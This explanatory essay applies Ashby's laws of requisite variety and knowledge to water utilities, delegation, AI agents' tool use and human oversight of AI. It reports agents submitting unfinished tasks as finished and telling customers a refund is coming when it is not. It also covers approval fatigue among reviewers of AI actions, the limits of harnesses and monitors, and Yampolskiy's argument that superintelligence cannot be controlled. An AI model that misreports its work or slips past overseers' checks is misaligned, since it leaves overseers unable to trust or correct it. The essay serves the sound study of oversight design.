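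The study covers 16 large American water utilities from 1990 to 2024. It classifies their surroundings by dryness, seasons and the diversity of their water sources, and their institutions by cost and flexibility. Under "constrained" institutions, state regulators oversee water rates and utilities have limited discretion. Under "enabled" institutions, utilities must plan for droughts but have more freedom in how they respond. Under "decentralised" institutions, utilities face neither state oversight of rates nor a requirement to plan for droughts. The study's hypothesis was that constrained institutions would suit only simple conditions.

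Sorting the study's list of 15 drought responses by type of institution gives this result:

| Institution | Cities | Effective | Ineffective | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabled | Atlanta, Charlotte, Phoenix, Santa Rosa | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Decentralised | Boston, Harrisburg | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Constrained | Indianapolis, San Antonio, San Jose | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The constrained institutions did at least as well as the others, although all three of these cities have complex water systems. The numbers are far too small to show that constraint helps, and in San Jose most of the response came from the state, but the results don't support the expectation either. The study reports a mixture of expected results and contradictions, with no consistent match between institutions and their surroundings.

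The study explains San Antonio's response to drought after the fact. The city responded promptly and well to a drought in 2011, which a constrained institution in a dry place shouldn't have done. The study suggests that San Antonio may operate as an enabled system because it has to take part in planning for the aquifer it draws on. That may be right, but testing it would mean classifying other utilities by whether they take part in such planning before looking at how they handled droughts.

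The study's choice of events also leaves out successes in Providence and Washington, which had droughts that never became crises. It infers the diversity of responses largely from laws and planning rules, without counting the actions each utility could take. Its most convincing material is the history of single cities. After Charlotte's drought of 1998–2002, the state introduced new drought information and a procedure for low river flows, and state and local bodies responded promptly in 2008 and 2012. But the 2008 measures were not enough to prevent the 2012 crisis.

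### One man-power

Ashby applied his law to politics in one remark, writing that Hitler's power of regulation over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", although people commonly said his control was total. He added that the future would have to test this, and that the statement's chief virtue was to be "exact and uncompromising".

Ashby didn't define a man-power, so this claim is less exact than it sounds. A natural reading is the amount of information one person can take in and act on. Suppose a minister is responsible for 5,000 schools, each of which may have to close on a snowy morning. If the minister decides each case personally, at one every ten seconds, they can decide only 360 in an hour.

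The minister could instead order every school to close. That order takes one bit and changes what happens in 5,000 places, which is why a dictator's power looks total. But it regulates very poorly, because it closes schools whether their roads are icy or dry.

By delegating, a minister can get the right decision for each of 5,000 schools without knowing the state of every road. The minister tells head teachers to close if the road outside is icy at seven o'clock, and each head teacher supplies the information about one road. Ashby's account of selection allows for this. In one of his examples, a husband decides that a new car must cost less than £1,000 and his wife chooses among the models that remain. The total selection can't exceed the sum of what each person contributes, but that sum can be much larger than either share.

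Ashby's limit therefore applies to what a ruler personally selects, not to how far events can follow the ruler's wishes. Davies classes delegation as giving up control at that level of detail, even though people who hire professional managers often pretend they are making themselves smarter. The minister no longer knows which schools closed because of icy roads and which closed because the head teacher wanted a day off. One could test how much control remains by changing the instruction in a randomly chosen half of the districts and counting how many closures change as intended.

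### A check for managers and regulators

The table applies the two laws to a council service that sends carers to people's homes, some of whom need insulin injections.

| Question | Answer for the care service | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What must stay acceptable? | Every client who needs insulin at 8 a.m. gets it by 9 | The only target is an average, such as visits per day |
| Which disturbances matter? | Sick carers, snow, broken-down cars, a client's sudden illness | The list comes only from last year's incidents |
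| Who sees them? | The client, and a scheduler who notices when a carer hasn't checked in | The news reaches the service in a weekly report |
| Who may act? | The scheduler, who can move visits or call an agency nurse | The person who sees the problem has to ask someone who doesn't |
| How fast? | Within an hour, including travel | Nobody has added up the steps |

Suppose the scheduler notices a missing carer at 8.10, takes 15 minutes to find a replacement, and the replacement needs 20 minutes to get there. The client gets the insulin at 8.45. If head office must first approve the cost of an agency nurse, which takes 40 minutes, the nurse arrives at 9.25. Letting the scheduler approve the cost would remove this delay, but hiring more nurses or buying better software wouldn't.

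A public regulator that oversees 400 such services with eight inspectors, each making 50 inspections a year, can inspect each service once a year. It can't catch a missed injection in time, so it has to check that each service can. An inspector can ask for the records of the last ten missed visits and see who noticed, who acted and how many minutes it took for somebody to arrive.

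## Applying the laws to AI agents that act as controllers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as searching a database or editing a file, and reading the results. The software around the model, called a harness, carries out each action and adds the result to the context, the text the model reads before choosing again. The agent's tools are its options, and its observations and memory supply its information. Its policy, the rule that turns a context into an action, maps disturbances to responses.

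Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle customer complaints. The agent can't correct a double charge without a refund tool, however well it understands the problem. If it has the tool but no access to payment records, it can't tell a double charge from two separate purchases. Even with both, it may send a replacement parcel to someone who is owed money.

Counting an agent's options is harder than counting a thermostat's. Ten tools allow 1,000 sequences of three calls, and an agent with a command line can type more commands than anyone could list. Yet none of those commands will restart a server if the agent doesn't have the password. Checking whether each row of the outcome table contains an acceptable outcome is therefore safer than comparing the number of options with the number of disturbances.

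### Agent Cybernetics

Wang and colleagues call their framework Agent Cybernetics. It turns six ideas from cybernetics into principles for designing agents, and the second principle is a version of requisite variety:

min(V(O), V(I)) ≥ V(W)

V(O) is the variety of the responses an agent can produce, V(I) is the variety of the internal states it can occupy, and V(W) is the variety of its environment. The smaller of V(O) and V(I) sets the agent's variety, so an agent that can give eight responses but distinguish only four situations counts as having 2 bits, not 3. This measure is better than counting tools alone, because a shortage of either options or information can limit what an agent can control.

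But like the popular rule about matching variety, the requirement leaves out buffering, so it is too strict. Suppose a web service can crash for any of 64 reasons, and a restart fixes all of them. V(W) is 6 bits, so by the principle, an agent needs 64 responses and 64 internal states. Yet an agent that restarts the service after every crash needs only one response and no information about the cause. The buffering term K is 6 bits, which cancels all of V(W).

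Meeting the requirement doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose each of the 64 faults needs a different repair, and an agent can distinguish all the faults and carry out all the repairs. If it chooses repairs at random, it still meets the requirement, but I(R;D) is zero and it fixes only one fault in 64 on average.

Wang and colleagues address part of this problem with the idea of a "selection cost", which is the capacity an agent uses to choose among many possible actions. They recommend that an agent normally work with a small set of relevant actions and open up the full set only when the small one fails. Their sixth principle, which is closer to requisite knowledge, is to keep a passage in the context only if it increases the mutual information between the agent's next action and the correct goal. A short note on why an attempted repair failed may therefore be more useful than the full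 error log.

The paper argues a position and reports no experiments, but its lists of failures are useful. One example is a coding agent that can't install a missing software package because it can only edit text. Another is an agent that sees a command fail but continues with its old plan, a failure the paper calls "feedback blindness".

### The Factorio proposal

In most tests of agents, the task doesn't change once the agent has started. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (Kant, 2025) proposes training and testing agents in a video game where players mine ore, build machines and connect them into an automated factory. Conditions in the game can change for as long as the factory runs.

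Kant applies requisite variety over time. A system stays viable as long as it can handle all the disturbances it faces at each moment. It has to add capacity before new disturbances arrive, and it should later drop what it no longer needs, because maintaining variety takes resources. For example, a factory that runs on coal might build solar panels before its mine runs out, then dismantle the coal plant.

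The word "subset" makes this version more accurate than a comparison of sizes. For example, a factory's preparations for ten kinds of breakdown don't help in a power cut if a power cut isn't one of the ten.

Under the proposal, a person or another AI acts as the evaluator and causes supply shortages and power failures while the agent runs the factory. The score is the number of "science packs" the factory makes per minute. Beginners' factories make up to about 30 and advanced ones 200 to 1,000 or more. Kant reports no trials. The score alone wouldn't show why an agent did well, since a factory with a large stock of iron can get through a shortage even if the agent does nothing. To find out, an evaluator could limit the stock, then give the agent an extra type of machine in some runs and an early warning in others.

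### Giving an agent more tools

The law of requisite knowledge suggests that an agent will choose wrongly more often if its options increase while its knowledge stays the same. Several experiments have varied the number of tools a language model can choose from. The two described in most detail here, by Repantis and colleagues and by Kher and colleagues, do not cite Ashby, and connecting any of these experiments with his law is an interpretation.

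*HumanMCP* (2026) offered three small models 10, 50 or 100 tools and measured how often they picked the right one. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 98.4% with 10 tools to 88.2% with 100, and the other two models lost about as much. These models are far behind today's best, so the size of the drop may not carry over to them. *JTPRO* (2026) compared lists of 500 and 1,000 tools. With the longer list, models chose the wrong tool more often, but when they chose the right one, they still filled in its details well. Rewriting the instructions and tool descriptions raised the overall success rate of one model, o3-mini, by 13.2 percentage points with 1,000 tools.

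Similar tools are especially harmful. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes lowered accuracy, and attributed this to near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions. This fits the point that a new option helps only if the controller can tell when to use it.

Accuracy can fall for reasons other than the number of tools. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that agents operating a computer did worse on tasks with more tools available, but those tasks were also harder. A fair test has to vary the number of tools while keeping the tasks the same.

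*TimeART* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that knowledge decides whether options help. The researchers gave Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, tools for analysing series of numbers such as share prices and temperatures. When the number of tools rose from 5 to 21, the model's score without further training fell from 43.48 to 40.31. The score of a version trained on recorded examples of tool use, and on the results of its own attempts, rose from 48.50 to 57.05.

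### Filtering the tools first

Many harnesses search the list of tools and show the model only a few. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, tested how short the list should be. A keyword search ranked 370 tools for each of 120 requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose one tool from the top of the ranking. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of correct choices:

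| Where the search ranked the right tool | Requests | Correct with one tool shown | Correct with five shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78 | 78 | 74 |
| Second to fifth | 23 | 0 | 14 |
| Sixth or lower | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 78 | 88 |

When Claude saw five tools instead of one, it gained fourteen correct choices because the right tool was on the list more often. It also lost four because it now had wrong tools to pick from. The law of requisite variety explains the gain, and the law of requisite knowledge explains the loss.

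Repantis and colleagues also trained a program to vary the length of the list, which averaged about two tools. When the right tool was on the list, Claude chose it 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% for lists of five. This is partly because short lists contain the right tool mainly for easy requests. Overall, the varying list did slightly worse than a fixed list of five, with 71.7% correct compared with 73.3%.

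Bits over random measures how good a list of tools is. It is the base-2 logarithm of how many times more often the list contains the right tool than a random list of the same length would. A list of one tool scores 7.9 bits here and a list of five scores 6.0, although the list of five led to more correct choices. Because the measure favors short lists, it should be reported with the success rate, as mutual information should.

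*LiveMCPBench* (2025) also found that filtering out too many tools can hurt performance. When its agent retrieved one tool at a time instead of five, its success rate fell from 78.95% to 64.21%.

A filter that shortens an agent's list of tools also needs knowledge of which tools are likely to be useful. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter built from records of successful runs. It looks up which tools followed the same sequence of calls, then favours those that agents used in similar conversations. In a simulated customer service department with 128 tools, GPT-5.4 chose the right next tool 57.2% of the time from the full list and 61.9% of the time from the filter's top five. The filter also cut the text the model had to read at each step by 80%.

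The filter helped most when GPT-5.4 had to choose between a general tool and a specialised one. In 315 steps, the right choice was one of five specialised tools, such as one for splitting a shipment. GPT-5.4 instead chose a general tool for viewing orders in 36.4% of these steps with the full list, and in 16.4% with the filter. In another case, a customer wanted a prepaid return label, but GPT-5.4 tried to start a return. The filter had ranked the tool for starting returns too low to appear, which left the model free to choose the correct one.

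A filter that only matches tool descriptions to the conversation can do worse than no filter. In a small test with 21 tools, GPT-5.4 was right 82.4% of the time with the full list and 72.7% of the time with only the five tools whose descriptions matched most closely. Removing options helps only when the filter adds information that the model lacks or doesn't use.

Better choices at single steps didn't always lead to more finished tasks. When GPT-5.4 had to continue from its own mistakes, the filter roughly matched the full list at best (58.3% against 58.2% with 128 tools) and did worse in 8 of the 12 settings Kher and colleagues tried. One early error could lead to a sequence of calls that the records didn't contain. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini, however, gained up to 15.2 points.

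### Changing the information instead

Other experiments keep the tools the same and change what the agent can observe. Zhang, Liu and Xiao (2026) did this in *Inhabitant*, and separately removed options. Their agent directs a simulated person through 75 household tasks, such as picking up a toy and throwing it into a basket. It can specify exactly where a hand should be at a given moment and ask for measurements afterwards. If the hand stops short of the toy, the agent can find out by how much and move the hand's target position by that distance.

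With both abilities, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 98.7% of the tasks. Without exact control of the body, it failed most of them, even though it still received all the feedback. Losing feedback reduced success less. In the comparison that tested this, the agent's success rate fell from 95% to 85% without the measurements, and to 70% when it also had no automatic check of whether it had finished. So in these tasks, a lack of options limited the agent more than a lack of information.

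Feedback also has to be specific. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus as planners for systems of several machines. With full feedback, their success rates were 87.9%, 76.4% and 81.4%, respectively. A version that reported only that an error had occurred ranked third out of four. Such a signal carries at most 1 bit of information, but identifying one of ten equally likely causes takes about 3.3 bits.

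Sometimes the information is available but the agent has to go and get it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, gave fifteen open-weight models tasks such as rebooking a train. In one condition, the first attempt at an important step returned an unclear reply, and the step had taken effect in half the runs and not in the other half. For a booking, the outcome table looks like this:

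| | Carry on | Book again |
|---|---|---|
| First booking worked | one ticket | two tickets |
| First booking failed | no ticket | one ticket |

Neither response is right in both rows, so the agent has to look up the booking before it decides. When replies were clear, the models completed 70 of 180 runs. When replies were unclear, they completed 67 of 180 runs if the step had worked but only 14 of 180 if it had not.

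In the logs, the unclear reply appeared in 310 runs. In 235 of these, the agent neither successfully checked the step nor successfully repeated it, and in 214 of those 235 it went on to submit the task as finished. The two best models completed 11 of the 12 tasks with clear replies, but only 11 and 12 of 24 runs with unclear ones. An agent that always assumed the step had worked would score about the same on the runs with unclear replies.

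Outdated information can also hinder an agent after it has been corrected. In another condition, Zhu and colleagues supplied an outdated fact first and corrected it when the agent used it. The models failed 52 of the 129 tasks they had completed when given the right information from the start, and completed 20 they had previously failed. They attempted each task only once per condition, so some of these changes are due to chance.

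### When a result reaches the agent and has no effect

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions where agents would find them. In 97.54% of runs on a set of everyday tasks with simulated apps, the model gpt-oss-120b read a help page stating that a command "returns the complete solution to this task", but it used the command in only 0.53%. In a set of command-line tasks, three models found the solution in about 80% of runs and opened or used it in 37% to 50%.

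An agent might have a good reason to leave a leaked answer alone, so these figures probably overstate how often agents overlook ordinary information. But how often agents used a leaked answer also depended on things unrelated to honesty. On the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it found when it reasoned briefly and 46% when it reasoned at length. On software repairs, adding a file-editing tool raised success but made agents less likely to use a solution they had found. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with the tool go straight to editing instead of examining their surroundings.

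An agent can even respond to a result in the wrong direction, like the thermostat with swapped wires. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, giving them four possible actions. The average probability of choosing the action that failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the harness recorded the failure.

Most of the effect came from the text of the failed command, which the models tended to copy, rather than from the error message. Replacing the command with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Telling the models not to repeat the command didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because it put the models back in the situation that had led to the mistake.

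Larger models also do worse when their histories contain many failed actions, but much of this correlation arises because hard tasks produce both failed actions and failed runs. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of tasks in a simulated household when its history contained no failed actions, and 6.7% when failed actions made up at least 40% of it. When the researchers inserted failures into the history without changing the situation, success fell by only 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than when they inserted neutral text of the same length.

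Keeping the full history can also make an agent perform worse. In the visual tasks of *VisGym* (2026), models did worse with their full history than with a shorter one, although they also did worse when feedback was removed.

### Diagnosing a failed agent

These experiments suggest a way to find out what a failing agent lacks:

| Fault | Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | It fails at one kind of task whatever the instructions, or tries a risky workaround | Ask a skilled person to do the task with the same tools and all the facts | Add the tool or the permission |
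| Missing observation | It treats two situations alike that need different responses | Tell it the missing fact and run the task again | Add a way to check, or make error messages specific |
| Wrong choice despite both | It picks a similar but wrong tool | Remove the similar tools and run the task again | Rewrite the descriptions, filter by past use, or train it on examples |
| Ignored result | It carries on as if a failed action had worked | Replay the step with a different result and see whether the next action changes | Make the harness stop it until it has dealt with the result, or allow more reasoning |

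Each test needs several runs because a language model's choices are partly random. An agent can also have more than one fault, so a remedy may be necessary even if it changes nothing on its own.

To stop agents from ignoring results, Wang and colleagues recommend that the harness reject further edits after a failed test until the agent has written down the cause. They also want a person to approve destructive commands. None of these experiments tested that form of the rule. Gumaan's results suggest that, at least for small models, blocking a failed command will work better than asking the agent not to repeat it.

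Suppose the shop's agent tries to refund a customer, the payment system times out, and the agent wrongly tells the customer that the money is on its way. The agent isn't missing a tool, because a person with the same tools could have looked up the refund and tried again. An engineer replays the step, replacing the time-out with the message "refund failed". If the agent now retries the refund, it can use a clear result but doesn't look for one when the reply is unclear, so the harness should look up the refund automatically after every time-out. If the agent still tells the customer that the money is coming, an automatic look-up won't be enough, and the harness should hold back the message until the payment system confirms the refund.

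## Applying the laws to human oversight of AI systems

When people supervise an AI system, they and their institutions are the controller, and the system's behaviour is the disturbance. Their possible responses include stopping an action, withdrawing a permission and switching the system off. The same system can be a controller in its own work. An AI agent that handles complaints for an online shop is a controller when it deals with customers, but it is also a source of disturbances to the shop's owner, because it may refund the wrong person or promise a parcel that doesn't exist.

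### Control as setting and reaching goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to reach them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, or a fair lottery, because nobody can reliably win it. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if forged evidence made with AI reaches a court faster than anyone can check it, the judges can no longer reliably reach sound verdicts. And people can have control without directing every detail, as a shepherd with a good dog controls a flock.

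Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and they need requisite variety. The goals of their subordinates, whether people or machines, must also fit their own well enough. The ability to set goals goes beyond Ashby's theory, which takes the acceptable outcomes as given.

Chin and colleagues also distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. A heater whose owner caps its power to save fuel has less effective variety than its design allows. They take Ashby's law to mean that effective variety must match the variety of the environment. This reading leaves out buffering. It also merges the variety of a controller's actions, H(R), with its uncertainty about which action to choose, H(R|D), which Heylighen and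 Joslyn keep separate.

For example, one supervisor's software may have no "stop" button, while another supervisor has the button but always presses "allow" out of habit. Both have an effective variety of zero, but adding a button would help only the first. A supervisor who presses "allow" and "stop" at random shows plenty of variety but no knowledge. Chin and colleagues would count random pressing as a fault in the control loop, so it can be detected using their full framework, but not by measuring effective variety alone.

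There is a trade-off between variety and alignment. Letting delivery drivers choose their routes allows them to get round a closed road, but also makes it easier for one of them to steal the parcels. Similarly, giving an AI agent read-only access to a database stops it from deleting customer records, but also from correcting a misspelt name. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off is not universal. A rule reduces what a controller can achieve only if it removes the last acceptable response to some disturbance, so a local courier loses nothing by forbidding its drivers to leave the country.

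Control can fail at any of the four requirements. AI can increase the variety of disturbances and weaken the people who have to deal with them. Chin and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who had used AI continuously became worse at finding adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. They also cite experiments in which people who practised fractions with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant.

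They don't think anyone can prevent every failure, so their advice to organisations aims to make failures recoverable. They recommend giving AI systems more responsibility in small steps, and going back a step once a system does worse than whatever it replaced. They would let AI help set everyday goals, where mistakes show quickly, but only advise on strategic ones, where a mistake may not show for years. They also warn against relying on a few suppliers. Three companies sold an estimated 88% of businesses' access to language models in late 2025, so a single fault could affect many organisations at once.

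### The argument that people have too little variety

A more pessimistic argument is that people can't control an AI more complex than themselves, because a controller needs at least as much variety as what it controls. *Requisite variety, autopoiesis, and self-organization* states this premise generally as a "law of requisite complexity", under which an efficient active controller must be at least as complex as what it controls.

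Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, makes a related argument about the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He defines the problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence, and he concludes that complete control is impossible. The part of his case that rests on cybernetics goes roughly as follows:

1. Conant and Ashby showed that a successful controller must have a model of what it controls.
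2. People can't model a superintelligence, so they can't control it.
3. To be safe in a world with almost unlimited possibilities, the superintelligence itself would need enough variety to deal with them, which means being able to create new knowledge.
4. Nobody can limit what such a system creates without taking away the variety that its safety requires.

Yampolskiy also draws on results from computer science, economics and ethics, and he offers a paradox in which someone orders an AI to disobey, and it can neither obey nor disobey without breaking the order. He accepts that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and that an AI with restricted abilities could be very useful and present only a limited risk. But he thinks partial control is not enough when a failure could end humanity.

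Sheldrake and Scheffler (2026), in *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0*, apply the argument to current coding agents. A harness around a language model has access only to the model's outputs and can intervene in only a few ways. They infer that no harness, however sophisticated, can regulate as well as software that models and regulates itself from within. They are developing a programming language based on this principle but have not yet evaluated it.

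### Replies to the argument

The premise that a controller must match the variety of what it controls is false as a general rule, since one response can deal with many disturbances. The good regulator theorem doesn't make up for this, because the "model" it requires can ignore almost everything about the system. The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives better support to Yampolskiy's first step. It shows that an agent that succeeds at many long goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. So the argument is stronger against people who hope to steer an AI in detail through any task than against people who want to keep it from doing a few particular things.

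That distinction leads to the most important reply, that only disturbances to what people care about count. Suppose a publisher uses an AI that can write more different texts than there are atoms in the universe. If the publisher wants only to avoid printing libel, two responses are enough, "print" and "don't print". This reply is a good one, but it removes only the need for many options, and somebody still has to recognise libel. "Don't print" must also be safe whatever the text is, and the AI must have no other way to publish. A "stop" button is much less useful for an AI that runs a power grid, because stopping it could itself cause a disaster. The more things people want to protect, the more disturbances they have to tell apart.

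People can also limit what an AI can affect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that human control doesn't require a person to review every action. Restricted permissions, automated checks and separate authorisation can keep consequential activity within limits that people can assess. If an agent works on a copy of a database, its mistakes don't affect the original, however varied they are. This is buffering, and it also answers Sheldrake and Scheffler. A harness doesn't have to match the variety inside a model, because the model can damage a database only by sending it commands. If every command passes through the harness, the harness only has to deal with those commands.

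Yampolskiy objects that most writers regard such restrictions as temporary measures at best. Another drawback is that the agent's work on the copy is useless until somebody transfers the changes to the original, and a person still has to judge them at that point.

Overseers can also use tools. A supervisor with software that scans every command can cover far more commands than a person reading them. Yampolskiy replies with Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial kind of behaviour. Useful checkers are still possible, because a checker can reject any program it can't verify instead of deciding every case. Such a checker also rejects some harmless programs.

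These replies differ in how far they depend on trusting tools. Limits on deployment depend on ordinary software such as access rights, which people can test without understanding the AI. The publisher has to trust a lawyer or another AI to detect libel. The reply about tools depends entirely on trust. If the checker is an AI as complex as the one it watches, people face an easier version of the original problem, because the checker has a narrower job and they can test it on cases where they know the answer. Those tests are weaker evidence of how it handles cases that no person can judge.

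The argument from variety therefore doesn't prove that people can't control a more complex AI. Chin and colleagues agree with Yampolskiy that complete control is impossible, but disagree with him about whether people can recover from failures. Yampolskiy thinks that with a self-improving superintelligence there may be only one chance to get it right. If so, overseers couldn't learn from their errors and would have to know the right response beforehand. Neither law can show whether that situation will arise.

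### The ethical regulator theorem

Yampolskiy also quotes Mick Ashby (not W. Ross Ashby), who points out that a controller can have a model and a sufficient range of responses and still fail to regulate effectively or ethically. Mick Ashby's ethical regulator theorem (2020) lists nine things he considers necessary and sufficient for a controller to be both effective and ethical. Six make it effective: clear purpose, truth, variety of actions, predictability, intelligence and influence. The other three are ethics (clearly ranked rules), integrity and transparency. He warns that designers who don't ask for ethics will get systems that neglect it.

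The warning is sensible, but the mathematics is weak. The theorem expresses a controller's effectiveness as a product:

Purpose × Truth × (Variety − Ethics) × Predictability × Intelligence × Influence

Nobody has units for most of these quantities, so nobody can calculate the product or test it. Halving a controller's truth and doubling its influence leaves its score unchanged, although powerful action on false information can do more harm than no action. The subtraction in the brackets means that every rule against an action makes a controller less effective and puts it at a disadvantage against an unscrupulous rival, whereas in Ashby's theory forbidding an action does no harm if other actions deal with the same disturbances. The theorem also assumes that somebody can rank ethical rules without ambiguity, but people disagree about how to rank them.

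### A reviewer who can allow or stop each action

Many companies have a person approve an AI agent's actions one at a time. Suppose 1% of the actions that an agent proposes are harmful. The reviewer stops 60% of the harmful ones, and by mistake also stops 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, this gives:

| | Allowed | Stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
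| Total | 9,445 | 555 | 10,000 |

The reviewer has enough options, since each kind of action has a correct response. What the reviewer knows takes a calculation.

1. The uncertainty about whether an action is harmful is H(D) = 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) = 0.081 bits. This is small because harmful actions are rare.
2. The reviewer stops 5.55% of all actions, so H(R) is 0.309 bits.
3. For someone who knows whether each action is harmful, the uncertainty about the reviewer's decision is H(R|D) = 0.293 bits. Nearly all of it comes from the harmless actions that the reviewer stops.
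4. The decisions therefore carry I(R;D) = 0.309 − 0.293 = 0.016 bits per action, about a fifth of the 0.081 bits at stake.

If the outcome is whether the decision was right or wrong, no outcome repeats within a column of the outcome table, so there is no buffering and H(E) must be at least 0.081 − 0.016 = 0.065 bits. The actual H(E) is about 0.30 bits, because the reviewer is wrong 535 times in 10,000. The bound is loose because it allows for a controller that adds no variety of its own, and this reviewer adds a lot by stopping harmless actions.

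The entropy of the outcome is even higher than it would be without a reviewer. If every action were allowed, there would be only 100 mistakes and H(E) would be 0.081 bits, though each mistake would let a harmful action through.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions allowed (of 100) | Harmless actions stopped (of 9,900) | I(R;D) | H(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.081 |
| The reviewer above | 40 | 495 | 0.016 | 0.30 |
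| A stricter reviewer | 10 | 2,970 | 0.011 | 0.88 |
| A perfect reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |

The stricter reviewer in the table stops 90% of harmful actions and 30% of harmless ones. This reviewer's decisions carry fewer bits of information than the other reviewer's and leave the outcome more uncertain, but they let through a quarter as much harm.

To decide which reviewer is better, the analyst has to compare how bad the two kinds of mistake are, which a measurement in bits leaves out. The reviewer in the example prevents 60 harmful actions but makes 495 needless stops, so the review is worthwhile if a harmful action is more than about 8 times as bad as a needless stop, leaving aside the reviewer's wages. Replacing this reviewer with the stricter one prevents 30 more harmful actions and adds 2,475 needless stops, so the change is worthwhile only if a harmful action is more than about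 83 times as bad. The strict reviewer is the better choice if the agent can delete a hospital's records, but the lenient one may be better if the agent can do nothing worse than misplace a file.

### How much real reviewers notice

Stopping 60% of harmful actions may be optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

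In normal use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's requests. If a reviewer stopped 13.6% of harmful actions and 3% of harmless ones, and 1% of all actions were harmful, the reviewer's decisions would carry only about 0.0015 bits per action, a tenth of the figure in the worked example.

Anthropic makes Claude Code and published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check. The testers also knew they were in a study and were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic adds that users approve 97% of requests, which by itself is weak evidence of fatigue because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if 1% of requests were harmful. The decline from 17% to 5% is stronger evidence, because the commands were clearly dangerous throughout.

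Over a longer period, reviewers of finished code seem to approve AI agents' changes more readily. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews, made over about seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Over the same range of experience, comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. The proposed changes did not get smaller. Approvals of changes written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

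Reviewers may have stopped looking carefully out of habit, or the agents may have improved, in which case approving more and commenting less would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation but say they can't establish the cause, because they had no direct measure of the code's quality. They tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the calendar date and found that experience mattered more. This helps only a little, because each reviewer gains experience as time passes. Measuring what the reviewers knew would require finding out independently which changes were faulty.

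Some requests also leave out what a reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents mishandling files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so even an alert reviewer can't tell from the request whether it is safe.

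In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had given up on reviewing this kind of information because of time pressure, fatigue or information overload. The study warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, and recommends that approval requests show whether an action can be undone. That would help reviewers focus on serious mistakes. Reviewers seem to examine some questions more closely than others, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them. But people may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

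People can approve more actions automatically without paying less attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to let it work and step in when something looks wrong. This is control by error, which suits mistakes that people can catch early and reverse, but not a command that deletes everything at once.

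People are also poorly suited to watching passively for errors over long periods, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). The paper adds that overseeing several interacting agents in real time may not be feasible, and that people who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to supervise it. The studies of doctors and fractions that Chin and colleagues cite are consistent with this loss of expertise.

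Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily add knowledge. Chin and colleagues describe a May 2026 Starbucks promotion in South Korea whose slogan an AI tool had reportedly helped write. Many people thought the slogan mocked the victims of a massacre on the same date in 1980. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed without opening the attachments. The slogan was apparently a late addition that nobody submitted for approval, so even a careful eighth reviewer might not have seen it.

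### What automated checks and interpretability can add

In *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, Neely (2026) recommends fewer requests, a short list of actions that always need a person, and a second check by a different system. He reports that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), call the underlying problem approval fatigue.

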